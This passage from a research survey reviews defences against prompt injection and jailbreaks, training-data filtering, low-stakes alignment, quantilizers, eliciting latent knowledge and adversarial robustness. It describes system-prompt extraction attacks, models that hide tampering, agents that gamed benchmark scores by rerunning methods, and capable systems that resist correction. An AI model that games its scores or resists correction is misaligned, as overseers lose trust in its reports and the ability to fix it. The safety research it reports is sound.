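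Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack in their tests succeeded. The change reduced completion of the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### What CaMeL leaves open

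CaMeL protects the agent's choice of actions better than their content. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient to a fixed plan, but it can rewrite the message. A rule about who may read the calendar wouldn't help, because the boss is allowed to read it.

Some requests don't fit a fixed plan. For example, an assistant can't plan to do everything on a to-do list before reading it. Other requests need very complicated plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the method to agents that operate a computer, and the agents' plans contain an average of 41 actions and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. More branches give an attacker more ways to steer the agent, since untrusted data can still influence which ones it follows.

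Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and say that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison, who called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI, was nervous about expecting ordinary users to think about security policies. If the rules are too strict, users get repeated permission requests, and most will probably end up approving everything.

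### Checking the output with ordinary code

A much simpler defence did well in Deep, Emmons and colleagues' *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). They put three secrets, such as a database access code, into a model's hidden instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them over up to 500 rounds of ten messages each. After each round, the attacker kept the messages that revealed the most and rewrote them for the next.

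Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. Telling the model never to reveal credentials failed after 49 rounds, and screening the user's messages failed after 39. Repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest among the configurations that leaked, at 277 rounds. The only two that never leaked had an output filter, a few lines of ordinary code that block any answer containing text from the hidden instructions. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000.

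The perfect record follows almost entirely from the design of the test, because the filter and the scoring both search for exact matches. A secret that the model paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter would have passed the filter and still counted as no leak. The attacker also had no reason to try these methods, because they would have scored zero. Each attack was a single message, so the test did not cover attacks that build over a conversation. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

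The other defences did better in the same experiment than its headline suggests. When Deep and colleagues combined them all without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but none extracted any of the three secrets. They also recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt, which is safer than any filter because a model can't reveal a secret it never received.

### Removing knowledge before training

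Limits on an agent's actions don't help much against jailbreaks, where the harm is in the answer itself. An output filter can search for a known password, but dangerous advice can take too many forms to list. A developer can instead try to ensure that the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal if it is jailbroken. This would be especially valuable for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't limit the number of jailbreak attempts, and anyone can remove a filter or retrain the model.

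In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology. They listed terms common in papers on dangerous pathogens and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier to put the harmless ones back in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

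O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the documents they had filtered out. The filtered models did much worse on multiple-choice questions about topics such as dangerous viruses, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attacker who has the weights, they trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant to this training, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

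This is a partial success against a strong attacker, but only for knowledge the model has to recall. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Adding Circuit Breakers, a training method that Nasr and colleagues later defeated as a jailbreak defence, helped prevent this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The test questions were also only a harmless stand-in for the knowledge needed to build a weapon.

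The Chinese company Moonshot tried the same approach with hacking in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. Moonshot says this reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than dangerous biology. Researchers had to discover in a laboratory how a particular virus mutates, and a model that has never read their findings can't easily work them out. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, and a model that understands how software works can often figure out how it fails. Removing that understanding would ruin the model for programmers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters,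 more than 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models. The greater general ability that comes with that size may also help it fill the gaps left by filtering. An attacker can also download the weights and train the model on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

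## Which ways of posing the alignment problem have allowed partial progress?

Switching off an assistant's sending tool and filtering a model's training data both reduce how much depends on the model behaving well. Alignment researchers have looked for similar ways to relax their own problem, which is getting an AI system to do what people intend even when they can't fully check its work. The simplest way is to allow the system to make mistakes, as long as no single mistake matters much.

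Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Recommending films is low-stakes in this sense, but running a system that could seize resources or corrupt its own training before anyone reacted is not. Christiano splits alignment roughly into the low-stakes part and handling catastrophes. He began with the low-stakes part because he could define it precisely and didn't yet know how to formulate the rest. He also reasoned that anyone who gets stuck on this easier part would have got stuck on the whole problem too.

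His definition uses three quantities. ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than

ρ · k · √T

If one decision can cost at most $1, retraining lags by 100 decisions and the system makes a million decisions, the formula allows a total loss of $100,000 (ignoring a constant factor), or 10 cents per decision. After 100 million decisions, it allows $1 million, or one cent per decision. If a single decision can cost a trillion dollars, the formula allows losses so large that meeting the goal is meaningless.

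Low stakes help because the developer can train on situations as they arise instead of anticipating every tricky one. When the inputs change, the system behaves badly for a while and then adapts, and the total harm done while it adapts is small. It doesn't have to be right the first time on the worst possible input, the requirement Carlini advised researchers to avoid. A theorem guarantees this kind of adaptation for simple models whose training problem is convex. Neural networks don't meet that condition, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly.

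### At most 19 mistakes

The halving algorithm, a textbook example from learning theory, shows how much correction can achieve. A developer has a million candidate rules for deciding whether an action is acceptable, and knows that one of them is right but not which. For each proposed action, the learner does the following:

1. Work out the verdict of every remaining rule, and go with the majority.
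2. Find out the right verdict.
3. Discard every rule that gave the wrong one.

Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules go. After m mistakes, at most 1,000,000/2ᵐ rules are left. The learner never discards the right rule, so this number can't fall below 1, and

m ≤ log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9

The learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs, even if an adversary who knows the algorithm chooses every action. The adversary's choices are not limited to a perturbation radius. With a billion candidate rules, the limit rises only to 29.

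For some sets of rules, no deterministic learner can do better. The Oxford lecture notes *Online Learning, Mistake Bounds, Perceptron Algorithm* prove that if the candidate rules include every possible way of labeling some d inputs, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make d mistakes. There are 524,288 ways to label 19 inputs "yes" or "no", so a set of a million rules can include all of them, which lets an adversary force 19 mistakes. A learner that randomizes its answers can still be forced to make at least d/2 mistakes on average.

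The algorithm ignores how much computation it needs, and nobody could run it on neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so even if someone could count the votes, the limit would be 16 billion mistakes. Still, it shows that an unrestricted adversary doesn't by itself make a problem hopeless, provided that people notice mistakes and can tolerate them.

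### Mistakes that nobody can undo or see

A limit of 19 mistakes is not enough if the first mistake is irreversible. The learner could avoid mistakes entirely by acting only when all the remaining rules agree, and asking a person whenever they don't. Each question eliminates at least one wrong rule, but possibly only one, so the learner might have to ask as many as 999,999 questions.

A mistake that nobody notices gives the learner no reason to discard any rule, so an adversary can repeat the trick indefinitely. If a supervisor is fooled into approving a bad action, the learner discards the right rule and the guarantee no longer holds.

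Low stakes don't remove this second difficulty. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand the steps. He also admits that nobody can compute each decision's true value, since the evidence may take years to arrive. One reader commented on his post that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment. This seems premature, because those techniques depend heavily on people judging the results, and in Christiano's difficult case people can't judge them.

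Developers usually handle fragile machine learning systems by deploying them, seeing what goes wrong and patching them. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* questions whether this will keep working. According to the essay, it works now because people are still more capable than the systems and can clean up after them, but a very capable agent will tend to interfere with attempts to correct it.

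The essay also argues that a person's preferences may be too complicated to write down or to learn by passive observation, so a system may have to become competent before it can learn to care about them. It might then be able to resist correction before it has any reason to accept it. The author thinks systems trained only to predict are less likely to interfere, but also expects them to be much less useful. The argument is theoretical and gives no estimate of how capable a system would have to be to resist correction. It does show that low-stakes alignment depends on people staying in control of retraining.

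### Choosing among the better ordinary actions

Irreversible harm can't be corrected afterward, so the alternative is to make it unlikely from the start. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this in a 2016 paper. Her example is an AI system told to make money on the stock market. A system that maximizes profit might cause a crash if that were profitable, because its instructions don't cover crashes, and nobody can list everything they should cover.

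Taylor's alternative is a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The trading system would work like this:

1. Start with the plans that human traders might choose, weighted by how likely a trader is to choose each.
2. Rank them by expected profit.
3. Pick one at random, according to the weights, from the top fraction q.

Any plan in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was among human traders, and all the others become impossible (a plan on the boundary may fall in between). If γ(a) is the chance that a human would choose plan a, and h(a) is the harm it would do, then

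expected harm ≤ sum over a of (γ(a)/q) · h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of a human's choice

Suppose one human plan in 100,000 would cause a crash that costs other people $10 million, and the rest are harmless. The expected harm of a human's choice is then $100. The worst case for a quantilizer is that all the crash plans are among the most profitable.

| Fraction q | Highest possible chance of a crash | Highest possible expected harm |
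|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates human traders) | 1 in 100,000 | $100 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.00001 | certain | $10 million |

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer picks a plan from the most profitable 1%, and the chance of a crash is at most one in a thousand. A maximizer would cause a crash every time if doing so were the most profitable plan. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers are the best strategies among those that limit expected harm in this way.

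This works even if nobody has defined a crash or thought of one. The limit on harm holds even if the profit ranking is badly wrong about some plans. The developer only needs human behaviour to be safe on average. As with randomized smoothing, an average-case assumption limits what happens under optimization, but here the limit is on expected harm, so disaster is still possible.

A quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximizer to do its job if human traders almost never would. This addresses the common objection that systems settling for "good enough" might do so.

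The limit weakens quickly with repetition. In the example, human traders who make 1,000 decisions have about a 1% chance of causing a crash, but the quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have a 63% chance. The limit is weaker still if harm requires a particular series of actions. A system that quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1 can make a harmful series up to 10 billion times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the developer then needs to know how people choose whole plans.

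The guarantee also assumes that unmentioned side effects are only ever harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives an example where this assumption fails. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do $1 million of unmentioned good and the other half do $1 million of unmentioned harm, so the average is zero and people's behaviour looks safe. If the harmful half scores best on the stated goal, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does $1 million of harm every time. If the unmentioned effects have no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

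Carey tested quantilizers on three simple video games with deliberately flawed goals. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. In all three games, quantilizers trained on human play did better than ordinary agents at the intended task. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee. The guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer, which a network trained on 380 recorded games of pinball only roughly approximates.

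Best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a second model picks the one it rates highest, has much the same property. It can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was before. FAR.AI's 2023 report, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, cites a study in which the method did about as well as reinforcement learning while staying closer to the original model. The drawback is that each response requires writing and grading N answers. Limiting the risk increase to a factor of 100 is practical, but a developer who needs the best answer in a billion can't get it this way.

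### Eliciting latent knowledge

Low-stakes alignment and quantilizers both relax the alignment problem. In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center published a formulation called eliciting latent knowledge, which still requires a solution to work in the worst case. It addresses the hidden mistakes that correction can't fix.

In the main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and is good at predicting what the cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might represent internally that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. The task is to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the system's internal state and truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

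People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. One reports what the system knows, and the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, which is when the reporter is needed and when the person can't supply a correct label.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu worked by alternating between two roles. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a way the world could be in which the strategy produces the wrong reporter. The builder then has to change the strategy. A single plausible counterexample is enough, and nobody has to run an experiment. For example:

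- The builder suggests giving the people who label the data better tools, so that they make fewer mistakes. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to predict what these better-informed people would believe, and some tampering would still fool them.
- The builder suggests favouring the simplest reporter, on the theory that telling the truth is simpler than modelling a person. The breaker replies that the system may think in concepts so unlike human ones that translating them is more complicated than modelling the person.

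In early 2022, the center offered prizes for new strategies. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but the problem is still open. The contest and the report produced a precise description of the obstacle and a long list of strategies with known counterexamples. The center has since looked for ways to explain a network's behaviour from its internals, and its game about detecting backdoors came out of this work.

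The method lets researchers reject a bad idea in an afternoon. But a strategy that would work in nine realistic cases out of ten still counts as a failure if someone can describe the tenth, so no strategy can partly succeed. The theorems came only after the center defined the smaller backdoor game, in which the trigger is chosen at random.

### One behaviour, almost no failures

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a worst-case problem experimentally by trying to eliminate one narrow behaviour almost completely. Its system used a language model to continue passages of fiction, and was never supposed to produce a continuation in which somebody got hurt. Injury was an arbitrary choice, standing in for some catastrophic behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define formally.

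In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to reject continuations that described an injury, and hired people to write passages describing injuries that the classifier would fail to reject. Some of these people had a tool that highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. The researchers added the successful attacks to the training data and repeated the process.

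On ordinary passages, the filter could be very strict without making the stories noticeably worse, and it cut the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to a few thousandths of a percent. The adversarial training had no measurable effect on that share, but it made the classifier harder to attack. The average time people needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

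Redwood's researchers later said that their first announcement had been too positive and that they had fallen well short of their goal. Failures still appeared in random samples, and some of the remaining failures were egregious. But they didn't consider the project a clear negative result, because better training choices might have produced better results.

Doubling the time per attack is a measurable gain, but a system that takes 44 minutes to defeat is still very far from one that never fails. The task was also broader than it looked. It covered only one behaviour, but attackers could write any passage they liked, and there are countless ways to describe or imply an injury. FAR.AI expects that methods capable of producing a robust injury classifier could also solve many other robustness problems. If so, Redwood had chosen the kind of problem Carlini later warned about.

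### Alignment with helpers that can be fooled

FAR.AI concluded that alignment methods should tolerate vulnerable components, because a main model may learn to exploit the helper models that train or check it. In 2023, it estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. FAR.AI used "solved" to mean only that attackers couldn't in practice cause a catastrophe, which is a low bar.

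FAR.AI's research on Go weakened the hope that more capable systems would become robust without special effort. Its researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped, but a later adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

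Fault-tolerant alignment, like limiting an agent's permissions, assumes that some component will fail and tries to contain the damage. FAR.AI suggests keeping the main model from querying any helper that isn't needed for training, and using several different kinds of helper so that at least one is likely to flag a problem. The helpers could still all miss it, because an input that fools one often fools others.

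Another proposal makes the task easier for the model that grades the main model. Normally, this grader has to be right the first time it encounters a new trick, or it will reward the trick. FAR.AI proposes regularly returning the main model to an earlier saved version and training it again with the updated grader. The grader then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. This resembles the halving algorithm, where a learner can withstand any adversary because it learns from every mistake. The proposal still depends on someone noticing the trick.

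Critics of FAR.AI's argument reply that standard training with human feedback already works this way. The reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, only has to be right about the answers that the main model currently gives. If the main model starts to exploit an error, the bad answers appear in the next batch that people rate, and the reward model learns from them. On this view, poor robustness only means that developers need more human ratings, and larger models have tended to need fewer.

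Defenders of the original argument accept much of this but doubt that the amount of human feedback and training needed will stay small. If people had to correct almost every exploitable error individually, the number of ratings could grow exponentially. Teaching a model skills that no human has may also take far more training than bringing out skills it already has, and people may not be able to rate answers fast enough. If training rewards bad behaviour even briefly, later corrections might teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it.

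The critics' reply is convincing for low stakes, the setting they have in mind, but it doesn't help when one bad action is irreversible or when the people giving the ratings are fooled too. Researchers could test the low-stakes disagreement by training one model in the usual way and another with FAR.AI's resets, then comparing how many human ratings each needs to reach the same quality.

### Failures that a benchmark can measure

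Much of the clearest recent progress has come from problems where solutions can be scored automatically. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of its model Claude look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. *Automated alignment researchers* reports that after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, they had closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels.

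*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each problem, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model and shared their results.

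The agents' score was based on three to five benchmarks for each problem. For each benchmark, a formula gives the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, so the agents had to improve on all of them.

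The top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in conversations where another AI model generated new situations to provoke the bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The agents had an advantage, because they could test about 150 methods per problem and keep the best, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

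The gains varied in size. On sycophancy, two runs with the full setup closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. On five of the ten problems, the chosen method also lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. These methods passed the check for lost abilities because it was too imprecise to catch drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent that optimized harder for a high score could manipulate the tests.

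These results don't yet meet the test for a partial win on jailbreaks and prompt injection. The agents' scores came from a few fixed kinds of attack. The AI model that tested the finished models invented new attacks, but in conversations of at most five turns. A skilled attacker who studies the defence and adapts to it would be a much harder test. The evidence is stronger for problems like sycophancy, where usually nobody is attacking and average behaviour matters more.

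A later experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65% with around 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training.

AI models do much worse when the score depends on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol,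 which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human answers are uncertain. When researchers rated the proposals separately, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by having the researchers discuss their disagreements in twos and keeping only the judgements they felt strongly confident in. Also dropping pairs of proposals with similar scores raised agreement to 77%. With 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

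In automated alignment research, someone has to decide which problems deserve a benchmark. In the August experiment, people had already chosen the ten failures and checked the tests by hand. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have no score to improve when a failure is rare or undiscovered.

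## Do results on an easier problem carry over to the real one?

Most of the progress so far has come from making a problem easier. Researchers fixed a small perturbation radius, chose a backdoor's trigger at random, tolerated occasional mistakes, or measured a failure with a benchmark score. The main objection is that the easier problem may be tractable only because it leaves out what made the real one hard.

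### Who has to keep changes tiny?

Gilmer and colleagues raised this objection against research on small perturbations in 2018. They sorted attackers by what they can submit:

| Class of attack | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so little that people can't see the difference | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Pirated video |
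| Non-suspicious input | Anything that wouldn't alarm a person nearby | A banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a particular content | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

More than fifty papers on defences had used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and can change it only within a small radius. Many cited security as their reason. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing example.

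In the usual examples, an attacker has little reason to make subtle changes. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which is easier than designing a subtle sticker and always works. A forger might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who looks at the picture will see the real amount. In a checklist published the following year, Carlini and colleagues recommended that anyone who claims a security benefit should model a realistic attacker and justify any limit on the size of changes.

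Even an attacker who has to start from a random image has an easier option, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the paper about how much this matters. He argued that the number of errors often matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Developers should therefore weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect attacks. In one comparison, a robust network was better than an undefended one only if attackers sent at least 7.1% of the inputs.

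### Necessary but not sufficient?

A common reply is that resisting small changes is necessary for security, even if it isn't sufficient. An attacker who can make any change that leaves a cat recognisable can make tiny changes, so a classifier must withstand those to be secure.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that robustness to small changes isn't sufficient for robustness to other kinds of changes. They tested Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the limit on pixel changes it was trained to withstand. When they changed only the background around each digit, without limiting the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also fooled it by drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, which took a median of six tries and no access to the network's parameters.

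Whether a system needs robustness to tiny changes depends on the system. A self-driving car has to cope with stop signs that have blown over, so its designers already need safeguards that work when the car can't read a sign. Those safeguards may also limit the harm from an invisible change. The case for robustness to tiny changes is stronger for a filter that blocks pirated video. If the filter could still catch videos that had been cropped or filmed off a screen, a pirate who wants a clear picture would have good reason to try tiny changes next.

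Progress against other attacks doesn't require small-perturbation robustness, though. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) introduces a test with eight kinds of attack that the defender may not train on. The attacker can, for example, warp the picture, add snowflakes or overlay a wood-grain pattern, and has white-box access to find the most damaging version. The table gives some ImageNet results from a later version of the paper.

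| Network | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under small changes (4/255) | Average accuracy under the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ norm | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ2 norm | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | Adversarial, ℓ∞ norm | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | No adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

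On the same network, training against small changes clearly helped with the other attacks. But the large ConvNeXt network, which has no resistance to small changes, did almost twice as well against the eight attacks as the ResNet-50 trained in the ℓ∞ norm. A newer design and more data helped more than adversarial training on an older network. None of these networks would be secure in practice, so the table doesn't refute the logical argument about a classifier that withstands everything.

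A classifier can also be too robust. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They altered digits within that radius so that people would read them differently, for instance turning a 3 into a 5. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the digits altered by hand, which is no better than guessing, and on 60% of those altered by a program. The certificate was still valid, because it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same within the radius, even if the right answer changes.

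A smaller radius avoids this, but then the classifier may fail on larger changes that people would ignore. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that avoids both problems is as hard as solving the original task. If a measure always put an image closer to every image of the same class than to any image of another class, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

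### How much robustness carries over

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of transfer between threat models, used 706 image classifiers to test whether robustness to the attack a model was trained on predicts robustness to other attacks. It does for attacks with larger radii or other norms, where it accounts for more than 70% of the variation between models (R² above 0.7). On CIFAR-10, R² was close to zero for two other attacks, one that warps the image and one that limits changes by how different the image looks. However, robustness to the training attack predicted robustness to recolouring fairly well.

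Even where robustness carries over, much of the gain disappears. A leading CIFAR-10 model from 2023 scored 70.7% under the familiar attack, 27 points above an older model's 43.3%. Its average score under six unfamiliar attacks was 35.8%, only 11 points above the older model's 24.8%. Li and colleagues extrapolated the overall trend and predicted that a model with a perfect score under the familiar attack would average only 52% under the unfamiliar ones.

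Some models don't follow this trend. One that ranked 70th under the familiar attack scored 46.2% under the unfamiliar ones, more than ten points above the model that ranked first. Li and colleagues ran the same standard attacks on every model, so an attack adapted to this one might reduce its lead. Still, a researcher who looked only at scores under the familiar attack would have passed over one of the more promising methods.

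Training on a wider range of attacks doesn't reliably help either. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training against one kind of patterned noise improved robustness to many other attacks, but training against distortions based on JPEG compression or wood grain reduced robustness to others.

Li and colleagues also tested the familiar attack on new kinds of image, such as foggy or blurred ones. Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10. For fog on ImageNet, ten extra points of robustness on clear images brought only about one extra point on foggy ones. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) concluded more hopefully in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* that both measured and certified robustness carry over to new kinds of image. They trained each model on several kinds of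 image, while Li and colleagues' models were trained on only one, which may explain part of the difference.

Resistance to natural corruption gives almost no protection against attackers. CARD-Deck, a leading method for handling such corruption, labelled 83.5% of unfamiliar pictures correctly, but only 0.5% once an attacker altered them. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem only by taking a vote over many noisy copies of each picture.

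When there is no limit on the size of changes, general improvements to a model seem to matter most. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on pictures with coloured masks, artistic styles and other obvious alterations. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in attack success rate (the share of correctly labelled images that the model mislabelled after the alteration), and a tenfold increase in training data with a drop of about 3. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so these two effects overlap. The attackers knew nothing about the models and didn't adapt to them, which makes this a much weaker test than Kaufmann and colleagues'.

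Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three networks on masked pictures. The training carried over to masks of new shapes but not to masks in new colours. Six people tested on the masks that were hardest for the models recognised more than 93% of the pictures at every difficulty level.

Experiments with text show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language-model classifiers, such as spam filters, to withstand a string of characters that an attacker adds to the end of a message. This training also protected them against a weaker attack of the same kind. When the attacker put the string 90% of the way through the message, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the string came at the start, no model of any size was reliably protected.

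*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that, in models that rank or score text, training against inserted passages often did little to protect against swapped words, and vice versa. Reward models were a partial exception, because training against inserted passages also helped them with swapped words.

### Would partial safeguards all fail together?

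The attackers in these experiments were people and fairly simple programs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has made the best-known case that partial successes against such attackers give false comfort about very capable AI. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) contrasts ordinary paranoia, which means thinking of possible attacks and blocking each one, with a security mindset, which means looking for a short argument, with as few assumptions as possible, that the system is secure. For example, an engineer worried about stolen passwords could encrypt the password file and guard the key. A better design stores only scrambled versions, which can be used to check a password but not to recover it, so security no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

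By this standard, surviving thousands of hours of attacks shows only that a filter stopped those particular attacks. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky adds that some dangers may not appear until a system is capable enough to be dangerous. He also says that a rapid gain in capability could break many safety properties at once, and that people might not get a second try.

Adding safeguards helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose a developer uses four filters, each of which stops 90% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If the same attacks get past every filter, one in ten gets through, and an attacker who can find those attacks will succeed every time.

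Image models share weaknesses. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 of them and found that adversarial examples built on adversarially trained models fooled other models more often than those built on ordinary models. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), attacks transfer especially well between models trained for robustness, but poorly from ordinary models to robust ones. An attacker who can study one robust model can therefore attack other robust models more easily, even if their developers shared nothing.

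Howe and colleagues studied whether a defence built against a weak attacker helps against a strong one. They trained classifiers on attacks that added random text, then tested them with an attack that searches for the most damaging text. The training cut the strong attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, which is still far too high, and large models benefited less. The gap between these two attacks is also presumably much smaller than the gap between a human tester and the kind of AI Yudkowsky worries about.

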